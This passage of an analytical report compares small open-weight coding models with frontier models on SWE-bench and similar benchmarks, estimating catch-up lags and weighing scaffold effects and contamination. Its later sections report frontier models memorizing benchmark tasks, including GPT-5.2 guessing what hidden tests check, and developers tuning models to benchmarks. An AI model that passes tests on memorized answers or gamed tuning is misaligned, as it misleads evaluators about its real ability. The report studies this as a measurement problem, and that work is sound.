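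Those differences are small next to the 31 points between Inkling 2 Mini and the top score. Qwen3.8-27B does compare well with Alibaba's own large models. It scores nearly twice as high as Qwen3.7-Max, the company's previous flagship, and 14.4 points below Qwen3.8-Max, which has almost 90 times as many parameters (2.4 trillion).

Inkling 2 Mini's six-point lead over Qwen3.8-27B amounts to about seven tasks, so it may not be real. In the same launch table, Qwen3.8-27B leads on Terminal-Bench 2.1, with 73.0% against 71.6%. Thinking Machines Lab's DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench figures for Qwen3.8-27B are identical to Alibaba's, so the lab probably copied them, and they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

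### Independent results and changing indexes

Most of the scores so far come from companies testing their own models, but Artificial Analysis tested Qwen3.8-27B independently in August 2026. Resellers such as Qubrid AI, which sells access to the model and so benefits from favorable results, brought the findings to a wider audience.

Artificial Analysis's Agentic Index measures tool use and tasks with many steps. Qwen3.8-27B scored 51 on it, less than a point above Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort. This is the most favorable comparison with a frontier model in any of the independent results, but the index covers much more than programming. On tests of programming alone, Opus 4.8 leads Qwen3.8-27B by 16.8 points on DeepSWE 1.1 and by 11.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

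The company's broader Intelligence Index combined nine tests in its August version, 4.1.1, including Terminal-Bench 2.1 as well as tests of science questions, factual recall and reading long documents. Qwen3.8-27B scored 52 at its highest reasoning effort, 44 at medium effort and 35 with reasoning switched off. Qwen3.6-27B had scored 38 with reasoning on. This large gain, measured by an outside tester, supports Alibaba's claim that the newer model is much better, even though the two models' SWE-bench Verified scores barely differ.

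At the highest effort setting, the model generated 160 million tokens to complete the index, more than three times the median for comparable models. At medium effort, it generated 75 million and still scored six points higher than Qwen3.6-27B.

These index scores can only be compared within one version of the index. Artificial Analysis listed Qwen3.8-27B at 52 in August 2026 and at 20 in November. The index must have changed, because the model hadn't become worse and had scored 35 in August even with no reasoning at all, so a lower reasoning setting can't explain the drop. Comparing scores across versions can also hide progress. Epoch AI recorded 49 for gpt-oss-20b on the version in use in August 2025, and setting that beside Qwen3.8-27B's 52 a year later would suggest that small models had hardly improved.

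Artificial Analysis has also changed its separate index for coding agents. According to AI Engineer, DeepSWE replaced a set of difficult SWE-bench Pro tasks there. Thinking Machines Lab's table also makes it easy to compare the wrong scores, because it includes a benchmark called SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard. Qwen3.8-27B scores 73.8% on that benchmark, 12 points higher than on Alibaba's version of SWE-bench Pro, even though the name includes "Hard".

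### How the lags compare with Epoch AI's estimate

The estimate of 6 to 12 months by Epoch AI dates from August 2025. Its earlier estimate, for open-weight models of any size, was 5 to 22 months. None of the four measures behind the newer estimate isolates agentic coding:

| Measure | What it covers | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A mix of tests, including the next two | 6.3 months |
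| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions from many subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Users' votes between two chat answers | 12.4 months |

The coding lags are similar. Models that run on a consumer GPU matched the eight frontier scores on SWE-bench Verified from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4.5 after 6.7 to 10.8 months, or about nine on average. The lag on SWE-bench Pro was within that range, at 8.6 months. The Terminal-Bench tie came sooner, after 4.9 months, while Opus 4.5's scores on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual remain unmatched after more than 12 months.

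The two methods measure lag differently, which makes their agreement a little less impressive. Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the best small models' scores over time and another to the best frontier models' scores, then measured the gap between the lines in months. A first-match lag also includes the wait for the next small model's release, so it tends to be longer.

An average of first matches also leaves out scores that no small model has matched yet. If a small model reached Opus 4.5's 80.9% tomorrow, the SWE-bench Verified average would include a new lag of more than 12 months. Epoch AI's lines don't have this problem because they use all the leading models, including those not yet matched.

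Epoch AI also found that small models were catching up in users' votes. They gained 125 points a year on LM Arena's rating scale, compared with 80 for frontier models. Small models' slower progress on SWE-bench Verified in 2026 is weak evidence against this, because scores on that test are near the maximum, which makes it a poor measure of how fast models are improving.

DeepSWE is a better test of whether the 6-to-12-month lag still holds for agentic coding. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 scored 72.7% on version 1.1 when it made the model generally available on 9 July 2026. For the lag to hold, a model that runs on a consumer GPU would have to reach that score between January and July 2027. Inkling 2 Mini is 24.5 points short, which is less than Qwen's small models gained between April and August 2026.

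## How much of each match comes from the scaffold?

Developers' own scaffolds raised the scores of both small and frontier models by roughly 5 to 12 points over a plain common scaffold, so most of the effect cancels out when the models are compared. When both run in the plain scaffold, a small model still matches GPT-5 after 8.5 months and Claude Sonnet 4.5 after 6.7 months. The lags behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 are about two months longer in the plain scaffold than in developers' own, perhaps only because some small models have no score in it.

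The comparison with Claude Opus 4.5 changes the most. No small model had matched it on the scores that developers published, but in an independent test with the plain scaffold, Qwen3.8-27B scored 86.0% and Opus 4.5 scored 76.4%. Qwen3.8-27B's score was also above the 80.9% that Anthropic reported for Opus 4.5. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scores lower with the plain scaffold than in OpenAI's published results, because it depends heavily on the tools and message format it was trained with.

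### How a scaffold changes a score

A scaffold sends prompts and runs commands, but it also interprets the model's output, handles errors, shortens the history when it gets too long and decides when to stop, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*.

Tool names matter because a model trained with a certain editing tool may keep calling it in a scaffold that doesn't have it, wasting a step each time. The model may also keep using the message format it was trained on. If the scaffold expects a different format, a sensible command can count as an error, and the run may end there unless the scaffold lets the model try again.

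Agents also fail some tasks because of limits on time and text. Epoch AI's setup for SWE-bench Verified stops a run after 2 million new tokens and grades whatever code exists at that point. One of the scaffolds in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) stopped any command after 30 seconds, so agents had to run slow jobs in the background and wait for them. Two others ran JavaScript with a different copy of Node from the one the grader used, which spoiled 13 runs.

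The scaffold can change a model's score greatly. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), OpenAI's o4-mini solved 54% of a 50-task sample of SWE-bench Verified in SWE-agent and 6% in a general-purpose agent. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared submissions to the public leaderboard that used the same model in different scaffolds. The typical gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 15.6 points. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet it was 29.8 points, but the lowest score came from the June 2024 version, so part of that gap is due to the difference between model versions.

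A scaffold's effect depends on the model, so subtracting a fixed number of points for each scaffold would not fix the comparison. GPT-4o did much better in Agentless than in a scaffold from the software company EPAM, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better on average in EPAM's. EPAM's scaffold also changed over time. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) lists three EPAM entries that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with scores rising from 39.6% to 62.8% in four months.

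### The tools gpt-oss-20b expected

OpenAI published scores for its gpt-oss models without disclosing the scaffold or most of the tools it used. Outsiders got far lower scores. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 62.4% in OpenAI's test but 26% on SWE-bench's public leaderboard.

Mavrin found a major cause in the leaderboard's logs. The model had called an editing tool named `apply_patch` 860 times, although the scaffold didn't have one. `apply_patch` is one of OpenAI's own tools, and the model had evidently learned to use it in training.

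To find the other tools, Mavrin took 651 pieces of reasoning from agent logs, gave them to the model without defining any tools, and recorded which tools it tried to call. It most often tried to call one for running commands and one for listing a project's folders. Mavrin also asked the model to list its tools, but it named more than 170, most of them invented. Mavrin then compared the names with the actual calls to separate the real tools from the rest. For example, the model mentioned a `delete_file` tool in 8.8% of its answers but never called it.

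The final set had tools for running commands, listing folders, searching, opening files and applying patches. OpenAI's guide puts tool definitions in the developer message, which contains the task instructions, but the model did not use the tools reliably when they were defined there. After Mavrin moved the definitions to the system message, which comes first, the model called the folder-listing tool on 98.6% of prompts that asked it to explore a project, compared with 29.4% when the tools were not defined at all.

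The other change was the message format. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models on a format called Harmony, which has separate channels for reasoning, tool calls and the final answer. Most software that runs the models converts Harmony to a more common format, and the conversion can distort messages. Mavrin's scaffold passed Harmony text directly to and from the model, and the model could retry a malformed call up to ten times.

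| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | Mavrin | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High effort | 60.7% | 60.4% | 56.2% to 64.8% |
| Medium effort | 53.2% | 53.3% | 49.3% to 57.7% |

Mavrin's restarts at high effort could have raised that score a little, but they are unlikely to explain the whole result, given the close agreement at medium effort.

Mavrin changed both the tools and the format, so the study doesn't separate their effects. It also has no score for gpt-oss-20b in the unmodified scaffold. Mavrin assumes the smaller model would score no higher there than gpt-oss-120b's 26%, which would put the total effect at 34 points or more. Mavrin's scaffold extended the simple one behind the leaderboard score, so the simple loop was not the problem.

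gpt-oss-20b therefore matches the October 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet only when run in a suitable scaffold. In a generic coding tool, it would probably fall short of even the June 2024 version.

### From 67.8% to 90.0% with the same model

Qwen3.6-27B has an even wider range of scores, all from the same released weights or a compressed version of them:

| Who ran it | Scaffold | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Independent developer | mini-SWE-agent | 67.8% |
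| Vals AI | mini-SWE-agent | 70.0% |
| Alibaba | Internal scaffold | 77.2% |
| Independent developer | Qwen Code with a custom proxy | 85.4% to 87.4% |
| Independent developer | Claude Code with a custom proxy | 88.0% to 90.0% |

The developer, who uses the name mrguo6221, described the runs in a post on Qwen's page for the model. The best result came from Claude Code, connected to Qwen3.6-27B through a proxy, a program of about 47,000 lines of code that translates messages between the two. The model ran on gaming cards modified to hold extra memory.

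The lower figure, 88.0%, comes from 440 tasks solved without retries. The developer then reran 13 tasks on which the agent or proxy had crashed, and six passed. Four more tasks, from a library for sending web requests, passed when the developer repeated their tests with access to a real website. Those ten tasks raised the score to 90.0%. Repairing crashes is reasonable, but 88.0% is the fairer single-attempt figure.

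The main problem is that the proxy is closed-source, so outsiders cannot tell whether it only translates messages or also gives the model extra attempts or task-specific help. The developer did publish the solutions, the grading reports and a description of what the proxy does, and offered SWE-bench's reviewers access to the code under certain terms.

The developer tried to rule out task-specific help by replacing Claude Code with Alibaba's agent, Qwen Code. The score fell by only 2.6 points, which shows that the high score doesn't depend on Claude Code. But both tests used the proxy, so they don't show how much of the score depends on it.

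The developer submitted Qwen3.6-27B's 88.0% to SWE-bench, but there is no sign that SWE-bench accepted it. When Liu and colleagues downloaded the public leaderboard on 30 July 2026, the two best entries had 79.2% each. This report therefore doesn't count the 88.0% as a match, although it is higher than Claude Opus 4.5's 80.9%.

The 67.8% and 70.0% scores are much easier to trust because two separate parties got them using the same public scaffold. The difference of 11 tasks is within the usual noise.

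### One plain scaffold for every model

The SWE-bench team wrote mini-SWE-agent to compare models rather than scaffolds. It gives every model the same instructions and a single tool, the command line. The model reads the issue, then runs commands one at a time, reading the output of each, until it submits a fix. The team says it fixes bugs in the program but does not tune it to raise scores.

However, the program has changed. Version 1 extracted commands from the model's ordinary text, while version 2 uses the structured tool calls that most recent models were trained to use. SWE-bench warns that scores from the two versions may not be comparable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70.6% on the leaderboard in 2025 and 72.8% in the update described in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026). No consumer-GPU model was in that update's top ten.

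The leaderboard covers few small models. *SWE-ABS* (2026) reproduces it as of December 2025, and only two of the models listed fit on a gaming card, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (9.0%) and Devstral Small 2 (56.4%). Vals AI, which evaluates models independently, used the same scaffold for its SWE-bench Verified table. That table adds both newer Qwen models, but Vals AI stopped updating it in September 2026.

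| Model | Developer's score | mini-SWE-agent | Difference | Source of the mini-SWE-agent score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.3% | 52.8% | 9.5 | SWE-bench |
| o3 | 69.1% | 58.4% | 10.7 | SWE-bench |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7% | 64.8% | 7.9 | SWE-bench |
| GPT-5 | 74.9% | 69.0% | 5.9 | Vals AI |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | 70.0% | 7.2 | Vals AI |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | 76.4% | 4.5 | Vals AI |
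| **Devstral Small 2** | 68.0% | 56.4% | 11.6 | SWE-bench |
| **Qwen3.6-27B** | 77.2% | 70.0% | 7.2 | Vals AI |

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) is the source of the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *SWE-ABS* lists 10.2% for that model, which is almost certainly an error, since it scored 63.2% in a version of SWE-agent with more tools.

All eight models scored lower in the common scaffold than in their developers' scaffolds. This weakens a match only if the small model lost more than its rival. Devstral Small 2 led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 5.7 points on the developers' scores. In the common scaffold, it lost 11.6 points and Claude lost 9.5, so its lead shrank by 2.1 points, to 3.6. Qwen3.6-27B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both lost 7.2 points, so they remained tied.

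An outside evaluator found the same tie using a public scaffold, which makes it less likely that the match came from Alibaba's internal scaffold inflating the score of the company's own model.

### Which dates change?

The table repeats the search for first matches using only mini-SWE-agent scores. Lags are in months.

| Frontier model | Score | First small model to match it | Lag | Lag on developers' scores |
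|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, November 2024 version | 23.2% | Devstral Small 2, 56.4% | 12.6 | 10, from May 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | Devstral Small 2, 56.4% | 9.5 | 7 |
| o3 | 58.4% | Qwen3.6-27B, 70.0% | 12.2 | 10.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.8% | Qwen3.6-27B, 70.0% | 11.0 | 10.8 |
| GPT-5 | 69.0% | Qwen3.6-27B, 70.0% | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | Qwen3.6-27B, 70.0% | 6.7 | 6.7 |
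| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.4% | Qwen3.8-27B, 86.0% | 8.6 | none after 12 |

The longer lags at the top may be due to missing tests. Neither SWE-bench's December table nor Vals AI's has a score for Devstral Small 1.1, KAT-Dev-32B or Qwen3.5-27B, so the search could not find these models. Qwen3.5-27B scored 72.4% in Alibaba's test. If it scored 7 to 12 points lower in mini-SWE-agent, as the other two small models did, it would still have beaten o3, and the lag behind o3 would stay at 10.3 months. By the same estimate, KAT-Dev-32B would score between 50% and 55%, too close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 52.8% to tell which would be ahead.

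Qwen3.6-27B's 5.2-point lead over Claude Sonnet 4 could be partly a difference between evaluators, because the two scores come from different ones. Vals AI's scores are higher than SWE-bench's by 4 points for GPT-5 and 7.6 points for gpt-oss-120b, but 3.2 points lower for Kimi K2 Thinking. The scaffold version and reasoning effort probably explain some of these differences. Qwen's 11.6-point lead over o3 is probably too large to be explained by the change of evaluator.

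The comparison between Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.5 avoids this problem because Vals AI tested both. Qwen leads by 48 tasks, which is statistically significant no matter which tasks each model solved. On this evidence, a model that runs on a gaming card matched Opus 4.5 in August 2026. It also beat Claude Opus 4.6, then six months old, which scored 78.2% in the same table.

Thinking Machines Lab's score for Qwen3.8-27B was 77.8%, 41 tasks below Vals AI's. That gap is too large to be noise, so the settings must have differed. Vals AI's figure is probably closer to what the model can do on this test. Vals AI gave each model the highest output limit available, which helps a model that reasons at length, and it has no competing model to sell. But part of the 16-point jump from Qwen3.6-27B could come from familiarity with the test, which using the same scaffold doesn't control for.

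Vals AI's table may include an even stronger small model, GLM 5.3 Flash, which scores 92.0%. The table doesn't list sizes, but the older GLM-4.7-Flash fits on a gaming card.

### The 2024 marks in older scaffolds

Neither version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is in the mini-SWE-agent tables, but similar comparisons are possible with two older scaffolds. In SWE-agent, GPT-4o scored 23.0% and the June 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6%. SWE-agent-LM-32B was the first small model in the leaderboard data to beat both in that scaffold, scoring 40.2% in May 2025. The matches therefore come about two months later than in the main record.

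SWE-agent-LM-32B was trained in SWE-agent, which gave it an advantage there. Devstral Small 1.1 was not, and it scored 38.0% in SWE-agent compared with 53.6% in OpenHands. That was still 4.4 points higher than the June Claude. So by July 2025 at the latest, small models had passed the June Claude, even without a scaffold that suited them.

Devstral Small 1.1's 4.6-point lead over the October 2024 Claude nearly disappears when Claude runs in OpenHands. Mistral reported 53.6% for Devstral and Anthropic reported 49.0% for Claude, but another team got 53.0% with Claude in OpenHands, only three tasks fewer than Devstral. The two models are then tied, so the date of the match stays the same. Devstral Small 1.0, which had seemed to tie with Claude at 46.8%, is 6.2 points behind Claude's OpenHands score.

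OpenHands isn't neutral either, since its makers helped develop Devstral. Claude's entry also used a version of OpenHands from October 2024, and the program may have improved by July 2025. Claude did worse in some other setups, and a Princeton leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified lists it at 38.0%. This match depends more than any of the others on the choice of scaffold.

### Is a common scaffold fairer?

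Mavrin's study is the best argument against relying on one scaffold. A test with only a command line partly measures how well a model works without its usual tools. If a developer trained the model on a particular set of tools that users can also have, the higher score reflects the performance they will get.

Frontier models have also scored lower in unfamiliar scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues cite Grok 4, which scored 58.6% in SWE-agent and 72% to 75% in the scaffold built by its developer, xAI. They also cite Claude Opus 4.5's scores on SWE-bench Pro, which were 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5 ranged from 33.9% in mini-SWE-agent to 49.6% in OpenAI's Codex, according to *QLORA SFT Distillation Effects on Qwen3.6 27B Agentic Coding Harness Fluency*.

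Newer models seem to depend less on their developers' tools. On the 53 tasks in *SWE-Serve* (2026), Claude Opus 5 scored 75.5% in mini-SWE-agent and 69.8% in Claude Code. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored 75.5% in mini-SWE-agent, compared with 73.6% in Codex. Vals AI found the same pattern on SWE-bench Verified, where GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% in Codex. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* tested three large open models in three scaffolds and found that the choice of scaffold mainly affected cost. One of the models, Kimi K3, used twice as many tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent as in the Pi scaffold.

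Some small models work well in more than one scaffold. *daVinci-Env* (2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter model scored 62.4% in SWE-agent and 59.8% in OpenHands, so not every small model loses as much as gpt-oss and Devstral do when the scaffold changes.

Epoch AI's scaffold is a compromise, with a command line, an editing tool in Anthropic's style and an `apply_patch` tool in OpenAI's style to suit models from both companies. Scores rose significantly when Epoch AI upgraded the scaffold and its limits in February 2026, which suggests that the earlier version had restricted the models' performance.

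Scores from the common scaffold are better than developers' own scores for dating matches when both models work properly in it, because neither developer chose the conditions. They are unreliable for gpt-oss-20b, whose low score there would mostly reflect missing tools. Developers' scores still show what a model can do in a scaffold that suits it, but the frontier model should then also be scored in a scaffold that suits it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet eventually reached 63.4% in an outside team's scaffold, possibly with several attempts per task. No small model in the main record beat that on a single attempt until Devstral Small 2 in December 2025, almost 14 months after the October 2024 version of Claude came out.

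## Could the models have learned the test?

The small models could have learned the test to some extent, but so could the frontier models whose scores they matched. Several studies have found that frontier models have memorized tasks from SWE-bench Verified, but there is much less evidence about small models. On 57 new tasks from February 2026, Qwen3.5-27B scored about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5, so that match doesn't seem to depend on leaked answers. Devstral Small 2 did much worse on the same tasks. The true lags are probably longer than the recorded ones, perhaps by a few months.

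Three problems could distort the comparison. The tasks and their fixes are public, so a model may have been trained on the answers. Some hidden tests reject correct fixes, which lowers the scores of models that haven't seen the answers. Developers may also train small models heavily for this one kind of test, in which case their scores would overstate how good they are at other programming.

### Why OpenAI stopped using the benchmark

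OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified but stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to stop too. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) is dated 23 February, the day before Alibaba released Qwen3.5-27B. The small models that first matched o3, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 therefore all came out after OpenAI had stopped reporting scores on the test.

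OpenAI audited 138 tasks, or 27.6% of the benchmark, choosing those that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked the faults they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details of one particular solution. One task comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Its hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the issue never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.
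- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the issue didn't ask for. One SymPy task comes from a code change that fixed three issues. The model sees only one of the three but has to pass the tests for all of them.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

In total, about 82 tasks were faulty, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could solve them without having seen the answers, a model that hadn't seen the answers could score at most 83.6%. The real limit is less exact, because o3 may have solved some of these tasks in some of its runs, and a model can sometimes guess from the surrounding code what a test expects.

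Near such a limit, a much better model scores only a few points higher, so a small model can match its score by gaining those few points. Claude Opus 4.5's 80.9% is close enough to the limit for this to matter.

Other tests are too lenient. The 30 best agents on the *SWE-bench* leaderboard had produced 11,041 patches that passed its tests, but 2,184 of them, almost 20%, failed the stricter tests in *SWE-ABS*. The top agent fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. Matches that depend on a point or two could easily change under stricter tests.

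OpenAI first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew that advice in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks are broken too.

### What frontier models remembered

OpenAI first noticed the leak when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks, worth 6.2 points in total, that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a new Django setting called `edit_only`, which the issue didn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added a setting of that name in about version 4.1, and included a guess that the hidden tests would check for it. Faulty tests make leaked answers more useful, because a model that has memorized the original fix can meet requirements that the issue doesn't make clear.

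Qwen3.8-27B must also have solved at least 12 or so of the faulty tasks, because Vals AI measured its score at 86.0%, or 430 tasks, and only about 418 tasks are free of the faults that OpenAI found. It may have remembered the faulty tasks, guessed well or found solutions that OpenAI's reviewers thought unlikely. This makes its apparent match with Claude Opus 4.5 in the plain scaffold less secure than the earlier matches.

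To look for leaks more systematically, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task. GPT-5 could see the task and its solution, and had 15 turns to get the other model to reveal details that weren't in the question. A separate model judged how much each answer gave away, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't supplied the answer in the strongest cases.

All three models remembered some tasks:

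- GPT-5.2 reproduced the change that fixed a Django login problem after seeing part of one sentence from the issue.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method that a fix to the astronomy library Astropy had changed, and quoted a comment from the code word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash recited the issue and the fix for another Django task from the task's ID alone.

OpenAI published examples but no count of the affected tasks, so its experiment doesn't show how much memorization raises a score. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic looked for signs of memorization in three SWE-bench test sets and left the suspect tasks out of its headline scores for Claude Opus 4.7.

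### Naming the right file without seeing the code

Researchers have measured memorization by giving a model too little information to solve a task. Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet only the text of an issue and asked which files the fix would change. The models saw no code or file names except any in the issue. For comparison, the researchers used 500 issues from five other popular Python projects in the BeetleBox dataset, and newer issues from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that keeps adding recent ones.

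| Issues | Named every changed file (3.5 / 3.7) | Named at least one (3.5 / 3.7) |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 500 | 65% / 63% | 73% / 71% |
| BeetleBox, 500 | 12% / 12% | 43% / 45% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025, 109 | 17% / 19% | 35% / 39% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025, 50 | 12% / 8% | 34% / 30% |

The first column of results exaggerates the difference. Fixes in SWE-bench Verified are short and mostly seem to change a single file, so naming every file is easier there. In the second column, which is a fairer comparison, the models still did about twice as well on SWE-bench Verified as on newer issues.

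*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) found a smaller gap. The best model tested, o3, named a correct file for 76% of SWE-bench Verified issues, while no model exceeded 53% on projects outside SWE-bench. The researchers also deleted the functions that a fix had changed and asked models to rewrite them without being told what the functions should do. Up to 35% of the five-token sequences in the models' code matched the original on SWE-bench tasks, compared with at most 18% on other benchmarks.

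These results affect the lags because o3 and both Claude models set scores that small models later matched. If memory raised those scores, small models had to reach a higher mark than they should have, and the measured lags are too long. But naming a file is much easier than fixing it, and a model that has read a lot about Django may know where its login code is without remembering any particular fix.

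### Disguising the code

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how much familiarity with a project helps with complete tasks. They made each project look unfamiliar without changing what it does by rewording the issue, renaming files and functions, reordering functions within files, and rewriting the code near the bug in a different style. For example, Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. The bug stayed in place, and the same tests graded the result.

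| Model | Original code | Disguised code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | −8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | −11.2 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | −6.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, 300 tasks | 56.7% | 42.3% | −14.4 |

The Gemini result covers only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, so it isn't comparable with the other three. Chen and colleagues tested some models on each change separately, and for those models the new names caused most of the loss. Rewording the issue had little or no effect, which suggests that the models were not simply recognizing a task's text and reciting the answer.

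When the code was disguised, the models spent most of their extra steps finding their way around the project. In one Django task, an agent took 37 actions to fix the original code and 217 to fix the disguised version, but produced the same patch both times.

The disguise might simply have made the tasks harder. To check this, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 SWE-rebench tasks that were newer than the model. It scored 17.3% with and without the disguise. This supports the memory explanation only weakly, because 17.3% is just 19 tasks. If the disguise had lowered the score by the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, the model would have solved four or five fewer tasks, a drop that random variation could easily have hidden.

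How much of this counts as cheating is also debatable. A programmer would expect a good coding model to know Django's layout, since that knowledge is useful to anyone who works on Django. The drop of 6 to 14 points therefore reflects both legitimate knowledge of well-known projects and memorized answers.

*BenchChecker* (2026) reports an effect of similar size using a different method. Removing the tasks a detection tool had flagged as leaked lowered the scores of the ten best SWE-bench Verified submissions by up to 11.8% in relative terms, enough to take a score of 75% down to about 66%. All ten lost more than 20% on tasks that would take a person one to four hours. Seven of the ten used Claude 4 models, so this too is mostly evidence about frontier models.

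### Did the small models learn the answers?

The research models of spring 2025 are the easiest to judge, because most of their makers used only training tasks from outside SWE-bench. The original training data for their base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, may well have included the benchmark's fixes from GitHub. But any fixes it had memorized helped it little as an agent before the extra training, which raised its score from about 7% to as much as 40.2%.

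That extra training may have helped the model use what it had already memorized. But the fixes were just as likely to be in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training data, and larger models generally memorize more of their training data. Leaked answers therefore probably helped the frontier models at least as much in these early matches.

Mistral, OpenAI and Alibaba haven't published full lists of the tasks they used to train Devstral, gpt-oss and the newer Qwen models, so outsiders can't check for overlap with the test.

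Developers can also tune a model to a benchmark without showing it the answers, by training it on thousands of similar tasks. Epoch AI warns that this is more common among small open models, and the coding results give that warning some support. Specialized training roughly doubled the score of one 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, and gpt-oss-20b beat o3-mini at fixing GitHub issues but not at customer service.

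Users sometimes call this "benchmaxing", but they don't always mean the same thing. In a discussion on Qwen's page for Qwen3.8-27B, one user complained that Alibaba had made very long reasoning the default, which improved the scores but used far more tokens. Another replied that the comparison was fair because Alibaba had compared the model with Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum effort. Long reasoning makes a model slower, but it isn't a sign that the model learned the test.

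### Do the matches survive on fresh tasks?

The simplest way to rule out leaked answers is to use issues that are newer than the model. Nebius' *SWE-rebench* regularly adds tasks from active projects and flags results on tasks older than the model. It runs all ordinary models in one scaffold and gives them the names of functions that the tests call, where a valid solution might otherwise fail for using a different name.

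SWE-rebench (2026) has results for 57 tasks from February 2026, drawn from 46 projects. Small models are in bold, and the SWE-bench Verified scores come from the developers.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench | Solved at least once in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | 60.0% | 69.6% |
| **Qwen3.5-27B** | 72.4% | 58.9% | 64.9% |
| **Devstral Small 2** | 68.0% | 38.9% | 63.2% |
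| **GLM-4.7-Flash** | 59.2% | 34.0% | 56.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62.4% | 33.3% | 47.4% |

On fresh tasks, Qwen3.5-27B is 1.1 points behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, a difference of less than one task, compared with 4.8 points on SWE-bench Verified. If leaked answers had helped Qwen more than Claude, the gap should have been wider on fresh tasks, but it was narrower. Qwen3.5-27B came out less than five months after Claude Sonnet 4.5, so by this test the lag was no longer than the 6.7 months in the main record.

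Most of the tasks were probably a little older than Qwen3.5-27B, which came out on 24 February. Alibaba would have had to collect and train on them within days or weeks, which seems unlikely. The small number of tasks is a bigger concern. The 95% interval around a score of 60% on 57 tasks extends almost 13 points in each direction. The leaderboard lists an uncertainty of less than one point for both models, but that covers only the variation between runs on the same tasks.

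On the fresh tasks, Devstral Small 2 is 21 points behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with nine on the developers' scores. The scaffold explains part of this, since the gap was already 14 points in SWE-bench's plain scaffold. Harder tasks also tend to widen the gap between two models. Claude's odds of success fell from 2.4 (70.6% in the plain scaffold) to 1.5 (60.0%) on the fresh tasks. If Devstral's odds fell by the same factor, its score would drop from 56.4% to about 45%. It scored 38.9%, but the difference of about six points is fewer than four tasks, so it is weak evidence of leaked answers or tuning.

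Devstral also solved 63.2% of the tasks at least once in five runs, almost as many as Qwen. It could therefore probably solve most of the fresh tasks that Qwen could, and its main weakness was inconsistency.

The leaderboard can't confirm or refute the matches with older frontier models, because it has no February scores for o3, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 or either version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or for gpt-oss-20b. The larger gpt-oss-120b scored 33.3%, but that is probably not its best result. SWE-rebench found in December 2025 that high reasoning effort nearly doubled the model's score, and the February table lists the high-effort version separately, without a score.

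### Gains on tests that developers couldn't prepare for

Using new GitHub issues rules out most leaked answers, but small coding models train on the same kind of task. A new test in a less familiar setting is a better check for tuning to that kind of task.

*Longtail-SWE* (Dobrovolskii, Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026), published in November, presents a benchmark of 202 tasks in 13 less widely tested languages, including Haskell, Kotlin, OCaml and Swift. AI models attempted each task, and other models checked the failures to see whether the task was at fault. The team then corrected unclear descriptions and unfair tests, and dropped the tasks it couldn't fix.

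| Model | Longtail-SWE |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.7% |
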